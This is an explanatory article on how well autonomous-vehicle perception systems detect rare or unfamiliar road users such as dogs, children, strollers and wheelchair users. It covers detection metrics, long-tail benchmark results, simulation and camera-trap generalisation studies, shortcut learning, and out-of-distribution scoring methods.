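Researchers usually report detection results as *average precision*, or AP. *Precision* is the share of a detector's reports that are correct. A detector attaches a confidence score to each report, and engineers set a threshold for this score. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more dogs. AP summarizes performance over all thresholds in one number.

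Suppose the test recordings contain four dogs, and the detector reports a dog five times. The table ranks the reports from most to least confident.

| Report | Is it a dog? | Recall so far | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 25% | 100% |
| 2 | Yes | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | No | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | Yes | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | No | 75% | 60% |

*Computer Vision based Animal Collision Avoidance Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta, Chand and Kavati, 2020) gives a common version of the formula. It multiplies each rise in recall by the highest precision at the new recall or higher, then adds the products. Here that gives 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 69%. The fourth dog, which the detector never reported, adds nothing.

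In nuScenes, a detection is correct if it has the right label and its centre is close enough to the real object's centre. For each kind of object, the benchmark calculates average precision (AP) at distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres and averages the four results. *Mean average precision*, or mAP, is the average of these AP scores over all kinds of object.

Detectors with the same AP can make a car behave very differently. One with an AP of 34 for dogs might find most of the dogs but also report many bags as dogs, while another might find only about a third of the dogs but raise hardly any false alarms. The score is therefore not the percentage of dogs found.

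### Children and strollers

Peri and colleagues took detectors built for the ten kinds of object scored in nuScenes and retrained them on 18, including rare ones. The most common of the 18 has 1,670 times as many labelled examples as the rarest. Ma, Peri and colleagues extended the work in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (2023) and have since updated it with detectors from 2026. The table gives their AP figures for CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector, as they added improvements one by one.

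| Version | Car | Adult | Child | Stroller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained on 18 kinds | 82.4 | 81.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One shared output stage for all kinds | 88.1 | 86.3 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Kinds grouped in a hierarchy | 88.6 | 86.9 | 0.1 | 8.7 |
| Camera detector added | 88.5 | 89.2 | 32.1 | 45.4 |

The hierarchy makes the network predict three labels for each object, such as "child", "pedestrian" and "object". This is meant to let what it learns from thousands of adults help it recognize the few children. Detection improved slightly for strollers but not for children. Mean average precision (mAP) across all 18 kinds rose from 39.2 to 40.4. Among the kinds with fewer than 5,000 examples, it rose from 3.5 to 4.3, but it fell from 3.4 to 2.9 with another lidar detector, PointPillars. None of the 18 kinds is an animal, so these results don't show whether a shared "animal" group would help with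 dogs and deer. That group would have far fewer examples to share than the pedestrian group has.

Adding a camera detector made a much bigger difference. The lidar detector locates objects well but often mislabels them, because a stroller, for example, is hard even for a person to recognise from a sparse set of laser points. Ma and colleagues match each lidar detection with a camera detection and use the camera's label when the two disagree. When they replaced the camera detector's output with the correct boxes and labels, mAP for the rare kinds rose from 29.2 to 73.6. Most of the remaining errors on rare objects therefore seem to come from the camera detector, and relatively few from the lidar missing the object.

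The danger of mislabelling a child depends on the label. Detectors often confused children and adults in tests by Ma and colleagues, who suggest that a small child close to the camera looks like a tall adult further away. A car that labels a child as an adult will still treat the child as a person who can step into the road, but it may fail to allow for a child's less predictable behaviour.

Within 30 metres, the best version scored 37.0 for children and 90.2 for adults. Its scores fell to 1.5 for children and 63.9 for adults at greater distances, such as the 40 metres to the shape at the kerb in the opening example.

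General improvements in newer detectors have not solved the problem. CCF, a 2026 detector that combines camera and lidar data in one network, scores 79.8 on the common kinds of object in nuScenes but only 9.2 on the rare ones.

### Dogs score below bollards

Argoverse 2 can be used to compare how well detectors find dogs and other objects. *Voxel Densification for Serialized 3D Object Detection* (2025) gives the AP of several lidar detectors for each of the 26 scored kinds of object. Its own detector, VDM-OD, builds on an earlier one called LION. VDM-OD divides the space around the car into small cells and spreads information from occupied cells into empty neighbours, so that more cells represent an object with few laser points.

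| Detector | Vehicle | Pedestrian | Bollard | Stroller | Dog | Wheelchair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 67.6 | 46.5 | 40.1 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| LION | 75.1 | 73.9 | 66.4 | 49.5 | 31.4 | 8.7 |
| VDM-OD | 79.0 | 75.9 | 69.9 | 39.5 | 33.7 | 7.8 |

Scores on dogs have risen from 3.9 to 33.7, but the best detector in the table still scores less than half as high on dogs as on bollards. Small size can't be the whole reason, since VDM-OD scores 60.9 on construction cones. Unlike a cone, though, a dog changes shape as it stands, runs or curls up. Rarity matters too, since VDM-OD and LION both score 0.0 on message board trailers, which are rare but big and rigid.

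These detectors use lidar alone, and nearly all the nuScenes results suggest that adding a camera would help. Argoverse 2 also includes objects up to 200 metres away, where a dog returns hardly any laser points, so the scores for nearby dogs are probably higher. Scores for rare types of object also vary widely. VDM-OD scored 2.3 points higher than LION on dogs but ten points lower on strollers, so a difference of two or three points is weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

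### Dogs from the internet

Internet photographs contain far more dogs than driving logs do. Gupta and colleagues tested a detector trained on COCO, a collection of 328,000 everyday images with labels for objects such as dogs, cows and sheep. They ran it on dashcam videos, compiled from YouTube, of animals on roads in India, the United States, Australia and elsewhere. The detector had an average precision of 81.1 for dogs and 79.5 for cows.

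Those figures are not comparable with the 33.7 for dogs in Argoverse 2, because Gupta and colleagues tested whether the detector could draw a box round an animal in a flat image, which is easier than placing it in three dimensions. Their test set was also small, and people had uploaded the clips because they showed animals, so there were fewer empty kerbs and bin bags to cause false alarms. Even so, the result shows that a network can learn to find dogs on roads without any driving logs. The detector's labels, which came from COCO, included elephants, zebras and giraffes but not deer.

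Vision foundation models, networks trained on very large collections of images, take the same approach further. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) presents a driving detector that uses two of them, OWLv2 to help recognise objects and Metric3Dv2 to estimate their distance. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, the detector scores 27.6 on the rare kinds in nuScenes, three times CCF's score and slightly below the 29.2 of their own method. Extra outside images for training the camera detector in their method raised the method's score on rare kinds by 6.6 points, compared with 0.8 from the hierarchy.

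Published driving logs alone are a poor source of animal examples. Data not limited to driving logs are much better, though the nuScenes tests on rare classes include people and strollers but no animals.

### Why more driving helps ever more slowly

A company could also keep driving until its logs contain enough animals, which works for common ones. If a fleet meets a loose dog once every 10,000 miles, it will record about 100 in a million miles. But if it meets a loose horse once every million miles, recording 100 will take about 100 million miles, and most of that driving will add pictures of things the network already recognizes.

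Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the number of rare situations makes this worse. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) cites his definition of an *edge case* as a rare situation that the designers have not provided for but that will come up often enough in a full-scale fleet to be a problem. Koopman's *heavy-tail argument* is that there may be so many kinds of edge case, each very rare, that engineers can't remove the danger by fixing the ones they meet.

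For example, if two fleets each drive a million miles in testing and meet a dangerous surprise once every 10,000 miles on average, each will meet about 100 surprises.

The first fleet can encounter only ten kinds of surprise, each once every 100,000 miles. It will almost certainly meet all ten within a million miles, and once engineers have fixed them, it will have no more surprises.

The second fleet's test results initially look much like the first fleet's, but it faces 10,000 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. Nearly all of the 100 surprises in testing will be of different kinds. If engineers fix every one, about 9,900 kinds will remain, and the cars will still meet surprises 99% as often as before.

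### Estimating the next surprise

A fleet's records help show which of these cases applies to it. The *Good-Turing estimate* gives the chance that the next encounter will be of a kind not seen before. It is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of encounters.

Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 encounters with animals or strange objects, and 40 kinds have appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next encounter will be with a new kind is 40 divided by 10,000, or 0.4%. At 500 such encounters a day, the fleet should expect about two new kinds a day.

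This works because the next encounter is in much the same position as one picked at random from the log. If the picked encounter is the only one of its kind in the log, it would have been new to anyone who had seen just the other 9,999. That is true of 40 of the 10,000 encounters, so the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is about 40 in 10,000.

Now suppose that the fleet carries on to 100,000 encounters, and 200 sorts have come up exactly once. The chance of something new has fallen to 0.2%, or one new sort a day. Halving it took another 90,000 encounters, about six months of driving. If the pattern continues, halving it again will take another 900,000, or nearly five years. A larger fleet would get there sooner, but it would also meet more new sorts each day along the way. (All of these numbers are invented too.)

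The estimate depends on what counts as a sort. If all dogs count as one sort, a fleet will soon stop finding new sorts, but it will keep finding them if a dog wearing a plastic cone counts separately from a dog in a coat. The estimate also requires future encounters to come from the same mix as past ones, which they won't when a fleet moves from Phoenix to a town with moose. Finally, a sort is logged only if the car or a person notices it.

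A car that has never seen a llama may still classify it as an animal because it looks like a sheep or a horse. Koopman's argument is therefore weaker for a system that generalises well than for one that needs separate examples of each kind of encounter. More driving can show how well a network generalises only if someone tests the network on things it hasn't seen.

### Searching for rare examples and making new ones

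Engineers can search a fleet's logs for rare animals instead of waiting for more to turn up. Motional, for example, looks for images on which its network is uncertain. One unusual sighting may lead engineers to dozens of similar ones that nobody had noticed, and labellers can skip millions of ordinary frames.

Argoverse 2 gives a rough idea of how much it helps to have more examples of rare objects. Wilson and colleagues picked its labelled scenes by hand to include crowds, odd behaviour and under-represented objects. It has about nine times as many scenes as the first Argoverse dataset and 23 times as many boxes for things other than vehicles and pedestrians. Ma and colleagues found that CenterPoint scored 30.2 on the rare kinds in Argoverse 2 and 3.5 on those in nuScenes, and they think the likely reason is that Argoverse 2 has more examples of each. The two datasets have different rare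 kinds and different sensors, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the difference is much larger than any improvement from the hierarchy.

However, a program that searches old recordings for dogs will miss the dogs it fails to recognise, which are the most useful ones for training the network. Searching for hard braking or uncertain predictions will find only some of them, because the network can misclassify a dog with high confidence while the car drives past it without incident.

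A cheaper approach is to reuse existing examples. Engineers can show rare objects to the network more often, or cut them out of one lidar scene and paste them into another. Ma and colleagues report that this works well for moderately rare kinds such as bicycles but does little for strollers and debris. If the data contain only forty dogs, the network sees only those forty, however often they are repeated. Reuse also makes rare objects more common in training than on the road, which leads to more false alarms. Peri and colleagues stopped repeating and pasting objects for the last five of 20 rounds of training. CenterPoint's score on rare kinds rose from 4.3 to 7.4, but its score on common kinds fell from 77.1 to 73.8, and PointPillars got worse on both.

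Simulation can supply animals that no car has recorded. Rahmani and colleagues distinguish methods that detect edge cases in existing data from methods that generate them, and note that experts can use their knowledge to anticipate cases missing from the data. For example, someone who knows that moose cross a certain highway can add moose to a simulator before a self-driving car drives there. The latest version of this idea is the *world model*, a network that generates scenes and predicts how they will unfold. Waymo introduced one in 2026 to simulate drives, including situations too rare to collect on the road.

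Developers can generate scenes of rare animal encounters instead of waiting to record them, but the scenes depend on what the generator has learned about animals. If its deer always walk across the road at an even pace, a car trained on them may be unprepared for one that freezes and then bolts. Rahmani and colleagues list the gap between simulation and reality among the main unsolved problems in the field. A fair test would train the same detector with and without the generated deer, then compare its recall and false alarms on recordings of real deer, so researchers would still need to collect those recordings.

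## How trained systems fail on unfamiliar animals, people and places

Researchers have tested trained systems on new kinds of object and on known kinds in new conditions. The systems nearly always did worse than on familiar material, but how much worse varied greatly. The pattern of failures suggests which features the networks had learned to rely on.

### Swapping a pedestrian for an animal

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested driving models on unfamiliar animals in CARLA, a simulator commonly used in academic self-driving research. It used 100 pairs of short routes. The routes in each pair have the same road, starting positions and traffic, and differ in one planned change. In one pair, for example, a pedestrian crosses in front of the car on the first route, and one of 17 kinds of animal crosses on the second. If a model repeatedly stops for the pedestrian but hits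 the animal, the swap is almost certainly the reason.

CARLA normally has only pedestrians in this scenario, so models trained to drive there had no practice with animals. The test's rules forbid training on the new routes but allow earlier training on internet images, so some models may have been trained on pictures of deer.

The model drives the simulated car throughout, and its choices affect what happens next. The test therefore measures whether the car stops for the animal, which is not quite the same as detecting it. The table shows how often seven trained models completed a route successfully. The last row shows the result for a program of hand-written rules.

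| Model | Input | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras, with a language model | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera, with a vision-language model | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
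| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | Exact information from the simulator | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The success rates of the seven trained models fell by an average of 22.8%, or about 15 percentage points. SimLingo had one of the largest drops even though it builds on a vision-language model with general training on images and text.

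Gerstenecker and colleagues also combine the success rate with a driving score that falls when the car breaks traffic rules or hits something. They use the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which is closer to the lower of the two numbers than to the higher. For the four models that scored above 70 on familiar routes (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0), they break down the drop in this combined score by what the car had to do.

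| What the car has to do | Example of the change | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down or stop for something that looks new | An animal in place of a pedestrian | 7.2% |
| Steer round something that looks new | An unfamiliar obstacle in the lane | 33.6% |
| Behave in a way it has rarely practised | Waiting at a completely blocked road | 53.6% |
| Ignore something irrelevant | Roadworks on the other side of the road | About 4% |

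The 7.2% drop is encouraging, but it is an average over a category that includes animals, partly covered stop signs and cars that brake without brake lights. Three of the four models handled the partly covered signs as well as clean ones. Gerstenecker and colleagues publish no separate score for the animal routes, so the drop for animals could be much larger.

The models' responses also depended on the animal. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras, and often misclassified or ignored pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD was more likely to report an animal as a pedestrian if it had clearly visible, human-like legs, and it placed its box around the legs. Below the belly, a deer has much the same outline as two people standing close together. A pig is low and compact, so the network had less to match.

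As with the sheep the classifier labelled a pedestrian, the wrong label still makes the car brake, but only for animals that look enough like people. The observation about legs is a plausible explanation for the failures, but it is supported only by example images, without rates for individual animals.

In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on photographs of pedestrians on real streets and recorded which of each person's joints were hidden behind something else. Hidden joints in the lower body reduced detection more than hidden joints in the upper body or head. This is some evidence that detectors rely on legs, but legs make up about half of a person's height, so the detectors might only need to see most of the figure. Either way, the result gives reason to expect that detectors will have trouble with a costume that covers the legs down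 to the ground.

### Obstacles that the car records and then hits

The models did much worse when they had to steer round an unfamiliar obstacle. On these routes, the four strongest scored between 11 and 23 out of 100. In one example, TransFuser++'s lidar clearly recorded the obstacle, but its network detected no object and the car drove into it. Many of the new obstacles came from the same library of 3D objects as those in standard CARLA scenes, so an unusual visual style is unlikely to explain the low scores.

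When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the main warning sign from a roadworks scene, the TransFuser++ model's combined score fell from 33 to zero, though the rest of the roadworks still blocked the lane. PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to zero when they removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign. PlanT 2.0 had apparently learned to change lanes for cones. It even swerved round a single mailbox on the centre line that wasn't in its way, because the mailbox stood where a cone would normally be.

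PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, so bad sensor data can't explain its failures. Even after a car on the road detects a dog, its planner still has to treat the unfamiliar object in the lane as something to avoid. TransFuser++ failed in the same way when vehicles blocked the whole road. In one run, it correctly detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to continue at full speed.

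In the most extreme scenario, a wall blocked the road, and the car had to wait in front of it for 60 seconds until the simulator removed it. The wall carried a full-size photograph of a road in four cases out of five and was brick in the fifth. All four models' scores fell from about 100 to zero, so they failed at the brick wall too. SimLingo adjusted its planned path to the road in the photograph and correctly identified a car in it. TransFuser++ failed even though it had lidar, which measures a flat surface regardless of what is printed on it.

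SimLingo drove badly when people walked along the lane instead of crossing it. The car should have followed them slowly or overtaken with plenty of room. Its score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it hit someone in 87% of runs. Its written explanations of its driving often described a car or cyclist ahead that did not exist. In its training data, when the car had to follow something, it was nearly always a vehicle.

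The models did better with distractions, which included pictures of a running child printed on advertisements and bus stops. Ignoring a printed child is correct, but a model can do so without detecting that the child is a picture. Given what happened at the wall, it would be rash to assume these models can tell pictures from real things.

The rule-based expert's combined score fell by only 1.7%, which shows that the routes are possible to drive. It doesn't show that hand-written rules generalise better than trained networks, because Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the expert to cover the new scenarios and gave it the simulator's record of where everything was.

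They also limit their claims to simulation, arguing that doing well in CARLA, whose graphics are only roughly realistic, is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. Even "necessary" may be too strong for animals, since a network trained on photographs of real pigs could recognise a real pig and miss a simulated one. CARLA also has far less variety than a robotaxi fleet's recordings, which makes it easier for a model to do well by relying on cones and warning signs. The 100 pairs cover 17 scenarios, an average of about six each, so the results for single scenarios are rough.

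### The same animals in front of new backgrounds

A trained system can fail when only the location changes. The classic test of this, *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), used 57,868 images from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. Camera traps are fixed cameras that biologists leave in the wild to photograph anything warm or moving that passes. The researchers trained networks on images from ten locations, then tested them on images taken on other days at those locations and on images from nine new locations in the same region, with the same species.

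The network misidentified the species in 19% of pictures from familiar locations and 41% of those from new ones. Beery and colleagues then cropped the pictures closely around the animal, which removed most of the background. Errors fell to 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones. The gap narrowed from 22 to 12 percentage points, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations.

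Adding more training images from the same locations hardly improved the network's accuracy at new ones. The network correctly classified 80.6% of cropped animals at new locations when trained on a quarter of the images from each training location, and 83.4% when trained on all of them. It needed about 10,000 training examples of a species to reach the same error rate at new locations that it reached with 500 at familiar ones.

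The systems' ability to find an animal carried over to new locations much better than their ability to name its species. The detectors' mean average precision fell only from about 77 at familiar locations to 71 at new ones. It was about 85 at both when Beery and colleagues grouped up to five pictures, taken roughly a second apart, and kept the most confident detection. A walking animal, unlike a dog curled up at the kerb, may turn side-on or step out from behind a bush within a second or two. A car three seconds away would get about three pictures at that spacing, but by the last it would have almost no room left to brake.

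Even those detectors were far too inaccurate for a car. With the confidence threshold low enough to find 95% of the animals, only about 1% of their detections were correct. At those rates, a detector would find 95 of the 100 dogs in the earlier example and raise more than 9,000 false alarms. The networks date from 2018 and newer ones are much better, but researchers are still working on transfer to new places. *WildIng* (2026), for instance, presents a model meant to handle the shift between camera traps in the Serengeti and the United States.

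In *Animal Detection in Man-made Environments*, Singh, Pietrasik and colleagues (2019) tried to detect large animals in Alberta, such as moose, elk and bears, from buses on highways and a vehicle patrolling an airport. Footage of moose at airports is scarce, so they trained eight detectors mainly on wildlife videos and photographs.

In one test by Singh and colleagues, the training images came from 33 videos and the test images from 539 others. In another, the training images came from all the videos, and the test images were the remaining frames. Both tests used roughly 1,000 training images for each kind of animal. The researchers scored each detector at the point where its recall equals its precision, so a detector that scores 50% misses half the animals, and half of its reports are wrong. Most detectors were nearly perfect when they had trained on frames from the same videos, but they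 scored between 35% and 60% on videos they had not trained on.

Singh and colleagues conclude that performance depends far more on the range of backgrounds in training than on variation in the animals' appearance. Their comparison doesn't quite prove this, because two frames from one video usually share the individual animal, the light and the camera as well as the background. The kinds of mistake the detectors made are better evidence. YOLOv3, one of the faster detectors, often found a deer but called it a bear if the scene resembled the training pictures of bears. Its score on new videos more than doubled when the researchers counted any animal label as correct. The other detectors made this mistake less often and more often missed the animal altogether.

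For a car, missing a deer is a much more serious error than mistaking it for a bear. Singh and colleagues tried tracking each detected animal from frame to frame and combining the outputs of several detectors, but neither method recovered enough missed animals to make up for the extra false alarms.

Cutting animals out of existing pictures and pasting them into photographs of airports and highways worked better. Detectors trained on 78 of these composites for each kind of animal beat detectors trained on 1,000 or 20,000 real images of each. But the test pictures were composites too, so the detectors may have learned something about pasted animals that doesn't apply to real ones.

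### Reflective clothing at night

Pedestrians are a known kind of object for every driving system, but their clothes can still cause failures. In *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, describes its track test of three 2023 cars with automatic emergency braking, which brakes for a pedestrian if the human driver doesn't. Each car drove at 25 mph in the dark towards an adult dummy that crossed its path.

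The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, much like a road worker's. The table shows how much speed the cars lost on average before reaching the dummy, using low beams. (A light level of 20 lux is what the federal government recommends for a crosswalk.)

| Car and lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
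|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, unlit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, unlit | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester, unlit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester, 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Across all runs, the Honda hit the dummy 84% of the time and the Mazda 88%. Neither car slowed for the dummy with reflective strips at any light level. The Subaru hit the dummy once, when it had the strips on at 10 lux, after slowing by more than 80%.

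Moving strips on the joints almost exactly reproduce Johansson's point-light walker. David Kidd, who ran the study, says that drivers quickly recognise a person from how the strips move. The Honda and Mazda systems evidently did not use the motion this way, and the strips probably interfered with their sensors.

IIHS doesn't know why the two systems failed. They may have had too few training examples of people in reflective clothing, or the strips may have reflected so much of the headlights' light that the camera couldn't detect the outline of the body between them.

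AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), from the American motoring association, reports a later test of four cars at a similar crossing, using a dummy in the brightest class of safety clothing. A 2024 Honda Accord stopped for the dummy in all five daytime runs. At night, it braked in three of five runs when the dummy wore ordinary clothes, but did not react in any of the five runs with the safety clothing. The clothing therefore caused trouble only at night, which points towards glare from the headlights, though daytime training pictures could also have taught the network to recognise the clothing only in daylight.

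A 2025 Toyota Camry avoided the dummy every time in both outfits, by day and by night, so the failure isn't a fixed limit of the technology. Night braking has also improved quickly. In the dark, none of the 2019 versions of the four cars avoided the dummy in ordinary clothes, while the newer versions avoided it in 60% of runs. The tests covered driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars and didn't include a robotaxi with lidar, which supplies its own light.

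### Children and wheelchair users

Detectors score low on children in nuScenes, and they also miss a larger share of children than of adults when they only have to find a person in a photograph. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images in which they had labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults.

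All eight detectors missed children more often than adults, including good detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which missed only 5% of adults but 26% of children. In the dark, the average miss rate rose to 63.2% for children and 37.7% for adults, although the night figures for children are based on only about 70 children.

Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they look smaller. Missed pedestrians of all ages tend to have small bounding boxes, and so do children. But children are also rare, at about 3% of the people in these images, so detectors may have had too few examples to learn their proportions and movements. Separating the two explanations would require comparing children with distant adults of the same height in the image.

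The 43.9% comes from the easier cases, because Li and colleagues counted only people at least 50 pixels tall and mostly in view. On the camera described earlier, a child a metre tall would be about 46 pixels high at 40 metres, which is below that cutoff. *Descriptor* (2026), which documents a driving dataset called LYNRED-MDS, calculates that emergency braking requires a car to detect a child of that height from as little as 16.5 or 23.3 pixels, depending on the sensor.

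There is much less evidence about wheelchair users. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (2025), a review of research on vulnerable road users, attributes detectors' failures on wheelchairs to the chairs' low profile and their resemblance to small vehicles or fixed obstacles, but gives no failure rates. The closest figures are the low Argoverse 2 scores for wheelchairs, though a low score for the chair doesn't mean that the car misses the person in it, who may be labelled separately.

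Mistaking a wheelchair user for a fixed obstacle is more dangerous than mistaking them for a small vehicle, because the car will predict that a vehicle can move but may predict that an obstacle will stay where it is. Wheelchairs also range from folding manual chairs to heavy powered ones, and *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026), a study of wheelchair access to automated vehicles, stresses that they don't all look alike. The study collected 467 photographs to test how well networks tell the types apart.

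Larger image collections exist, but they don't match road conditions. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes a collection of more than 17,000 images that includes people using wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames. All the images come from indoor settings such as hospitals. Given how a change of background affected the detection of moose and deer, a network that learned to recognise wheelchairs in hospital corridors would need careful testing before anyone relied on it in a street.

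### Shortcut learning

Gerstenecker and colleagues blame many of their models' failures on *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on a feature that goes along with the right answer in the training data but is not reliably connected with it elsewhere.

Suppose engineers train a network on 1,000 pictures of deer, all taken in woods, and 1,000 pictures without deer, all taken in streets. The rules "report a deer if there are trees" and "report a deer if something has the shape of a deer" both give the right answer for every picture. Training reduces the network's mistakes, and it can do that without the network learning the deer's shape. The trees may well be easier to learn, because they fill most of the picture.

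Testing the network on more pictures from the same two collections won't reveal the problem, because relying on the trees gives the right answer there too. The network could score 100% on those pictures and still miss every deer that steps into a street.

If the engineers add 50 pictures of deer in streets, the rule about trees misses all 50, and training makes the network rely on it less. A few well-chosen counterexamples can therefore help more than thousands of extra pictures of deer in woods. This fits the Alberta results, where 78 composites of each animal in the right surroundings beat 20,000 frames from wildlife videos. It also fits the camera-trap results, where four times as many pictures from the same places raised accuracy by less than three points.

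Shortcuts are hard to avoid with animals because each kind of animal lives in particular places. At the camera traps, every location had its own mix of species, so a network could improve its guesses just by recognising the location. On roads, nearly every dog in the training data may be next to a person, and nearly every cow may be in a field. Beery and colleagues show that a commercial image recognition service labelled cows on a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but for cows on a beach its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow".

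### Where the explanation works and where it doesn't

If shortcuts cause the failures, systems should do well in new conditions whenever the shortcut still works or was never useful. The camera-trap detectors are a good test because the background helps to predict which species is likely but gives little information about where the animal is in the picture. Memorising the background therefore helps a network less with detection than with classification. Detection transferred to new places much better than classification, as expected if shortcuts are the cause.

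The results on simulated deer are also consistent with shortcut learning. A rule such as "slow down for upright legs" would be a shortcut, since legs are not what makes something able to move. The rule works for deer and zebras but fails for pigs and crocodiles. A good score on deer is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything general about animals.

Reliance on misleading cues explains other results less well. When Beery and colleagues cropped away most of the background, errors still more than doubled at new places. The crops kept some background, but the cameras also differed, with some using infrared and others a white flash. The models that failed at the blocked road had trained only on obstacles a car could drive round, and had never seen a car stop and wait for the road to clear. They may have failed more because they lacked that behaviour than because they relied on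 a misleading cue. When reflective strips cause glare, or children are so far away that they appear small, the image may not contain enough information for any network to use.

These causes need different remedies. Training on pictures of animals in unusual places can stop a system from relying on the background to recognise them, and recordings of cars waiting at blocked roads can teach it to wait. But if glare has hidden a person's outline, the car needs a better camera or another kind of sensor.

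The most encouraging result for animacy is that detecting animals in general seems to transfer to new regions better than identifying their species. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) recommend using one general detector to find animals and a separate classifier, retrained for each region, to name the species. They report that species classifiers sometimes fail catastrophically in a new region, and they show the general detector finding animals in regions, and of species, that were not in its training data. However, they show this only with selected pictures and give no error rate, and a camera trap has a fixed view and doesn't have to detect animals in time to brake. Still, a car can slow down for an animal without identifying its species, so it needs only the general detection that transferred well.

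## Can a system tell that an object is unfamiliar?

A car can slow down for an animal it cannot identify, as long as its software doesn't mistake the animal for something harmless. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network trained only on pedestrians, cars, trucks and cyclists, which may classify a deer as a car with high confidence. Out-of-distribution detection should catch errors like this. The software calculates an *anomaly score* for each input and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold.

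### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest method takes the highest probability that the classifier assigns to any class, the *maximum softmax probability*, and raises an alarm if it is too low. The sheep in the first section got 82% for "pedestrian", so an alarm set at 90% would catch it. But the same alarm would miss any strange object that the classifier labels with 95% confidence, and it would go off for a real pedestrian in a blurry picture. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (Huang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) shows a lidar detector that reported a bike rack as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.86.

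The *energy score* uses the network's raw scores instead of the probabilities. With raw scores s₁, s₂ and so on, it is

energy = −ln(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … )

A high energy means that the network responded weakly to the object in every category. The table compares the sheep with an invented pedestrian.

| Object | Raw scores for vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
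| Pedestrian | 1.0, 9.0, 2.0 | 99.9% | −9.0 |
| Sheep | 1.0, 3.0, 0.5 | 82% | −3.2 |
| Sheep, with a much weaker response | −9.0, −7.0, −9.5 | 82% | 6.8 |

Softmax gives both sheep a top probability of 82%, but their energy scores differ by ten. An energy threshold of −6 would flag both sheep as unfamiliar without flagging the pedestrian. An even simpler method, *max logit*, checks whether the highest raw score is low.

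However, ordinary training doesn't ensure that strange objects get low raw scores. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) point out in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that the standard training formula gives the same result if every raw score rises by the same amount. Whether a sheep gets low scores depends on what the network happened to learn from the other categories.

### Distance from the training examples

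A classifier computes its raw scores from a long list of numbers called *features*, each measuring some pattern in the picture. Distance methods check whether these features look normal. Engineers run the training pictures through the network and record, for each kind of object, the average of every feature and how the features vary together. On the road, the software measures how far each new object's features are from the nearest set of averages.

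The usual measure is the *Mahalanobis distance*,

d = √[(z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ)]

where z is the list of features for the new object, μ is the average list for one kind of object, and S is a table of how the features vary together. The formula measures each difference against the normal spread. Suppose that one feature has a standard deviation of 1 among pedestrians and another has a standard deviation of 4. An object that differs from the average pedestrian by 3 on the first feature is three standard deviations away. An object that differs by 4 on the second is only one standard deviation away, so it looks more normal even though the raw difference is bigger.

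Nitsch and colleagues compared this distance with *cosine similarity*, which measures the angle between two lists of features and ignores their magnitude. They trained classifiers on objects from KITTI and nuScenes and used ImageNet photographs as the unfamiliar inputs. Cosine similarity was among the best methods in every experiment. But ImageNet photographs also differ from car-camera images in lighting, framing and the camera used, so a method could do well by detecting those differences, without detecting that a deer is a new kind of object.

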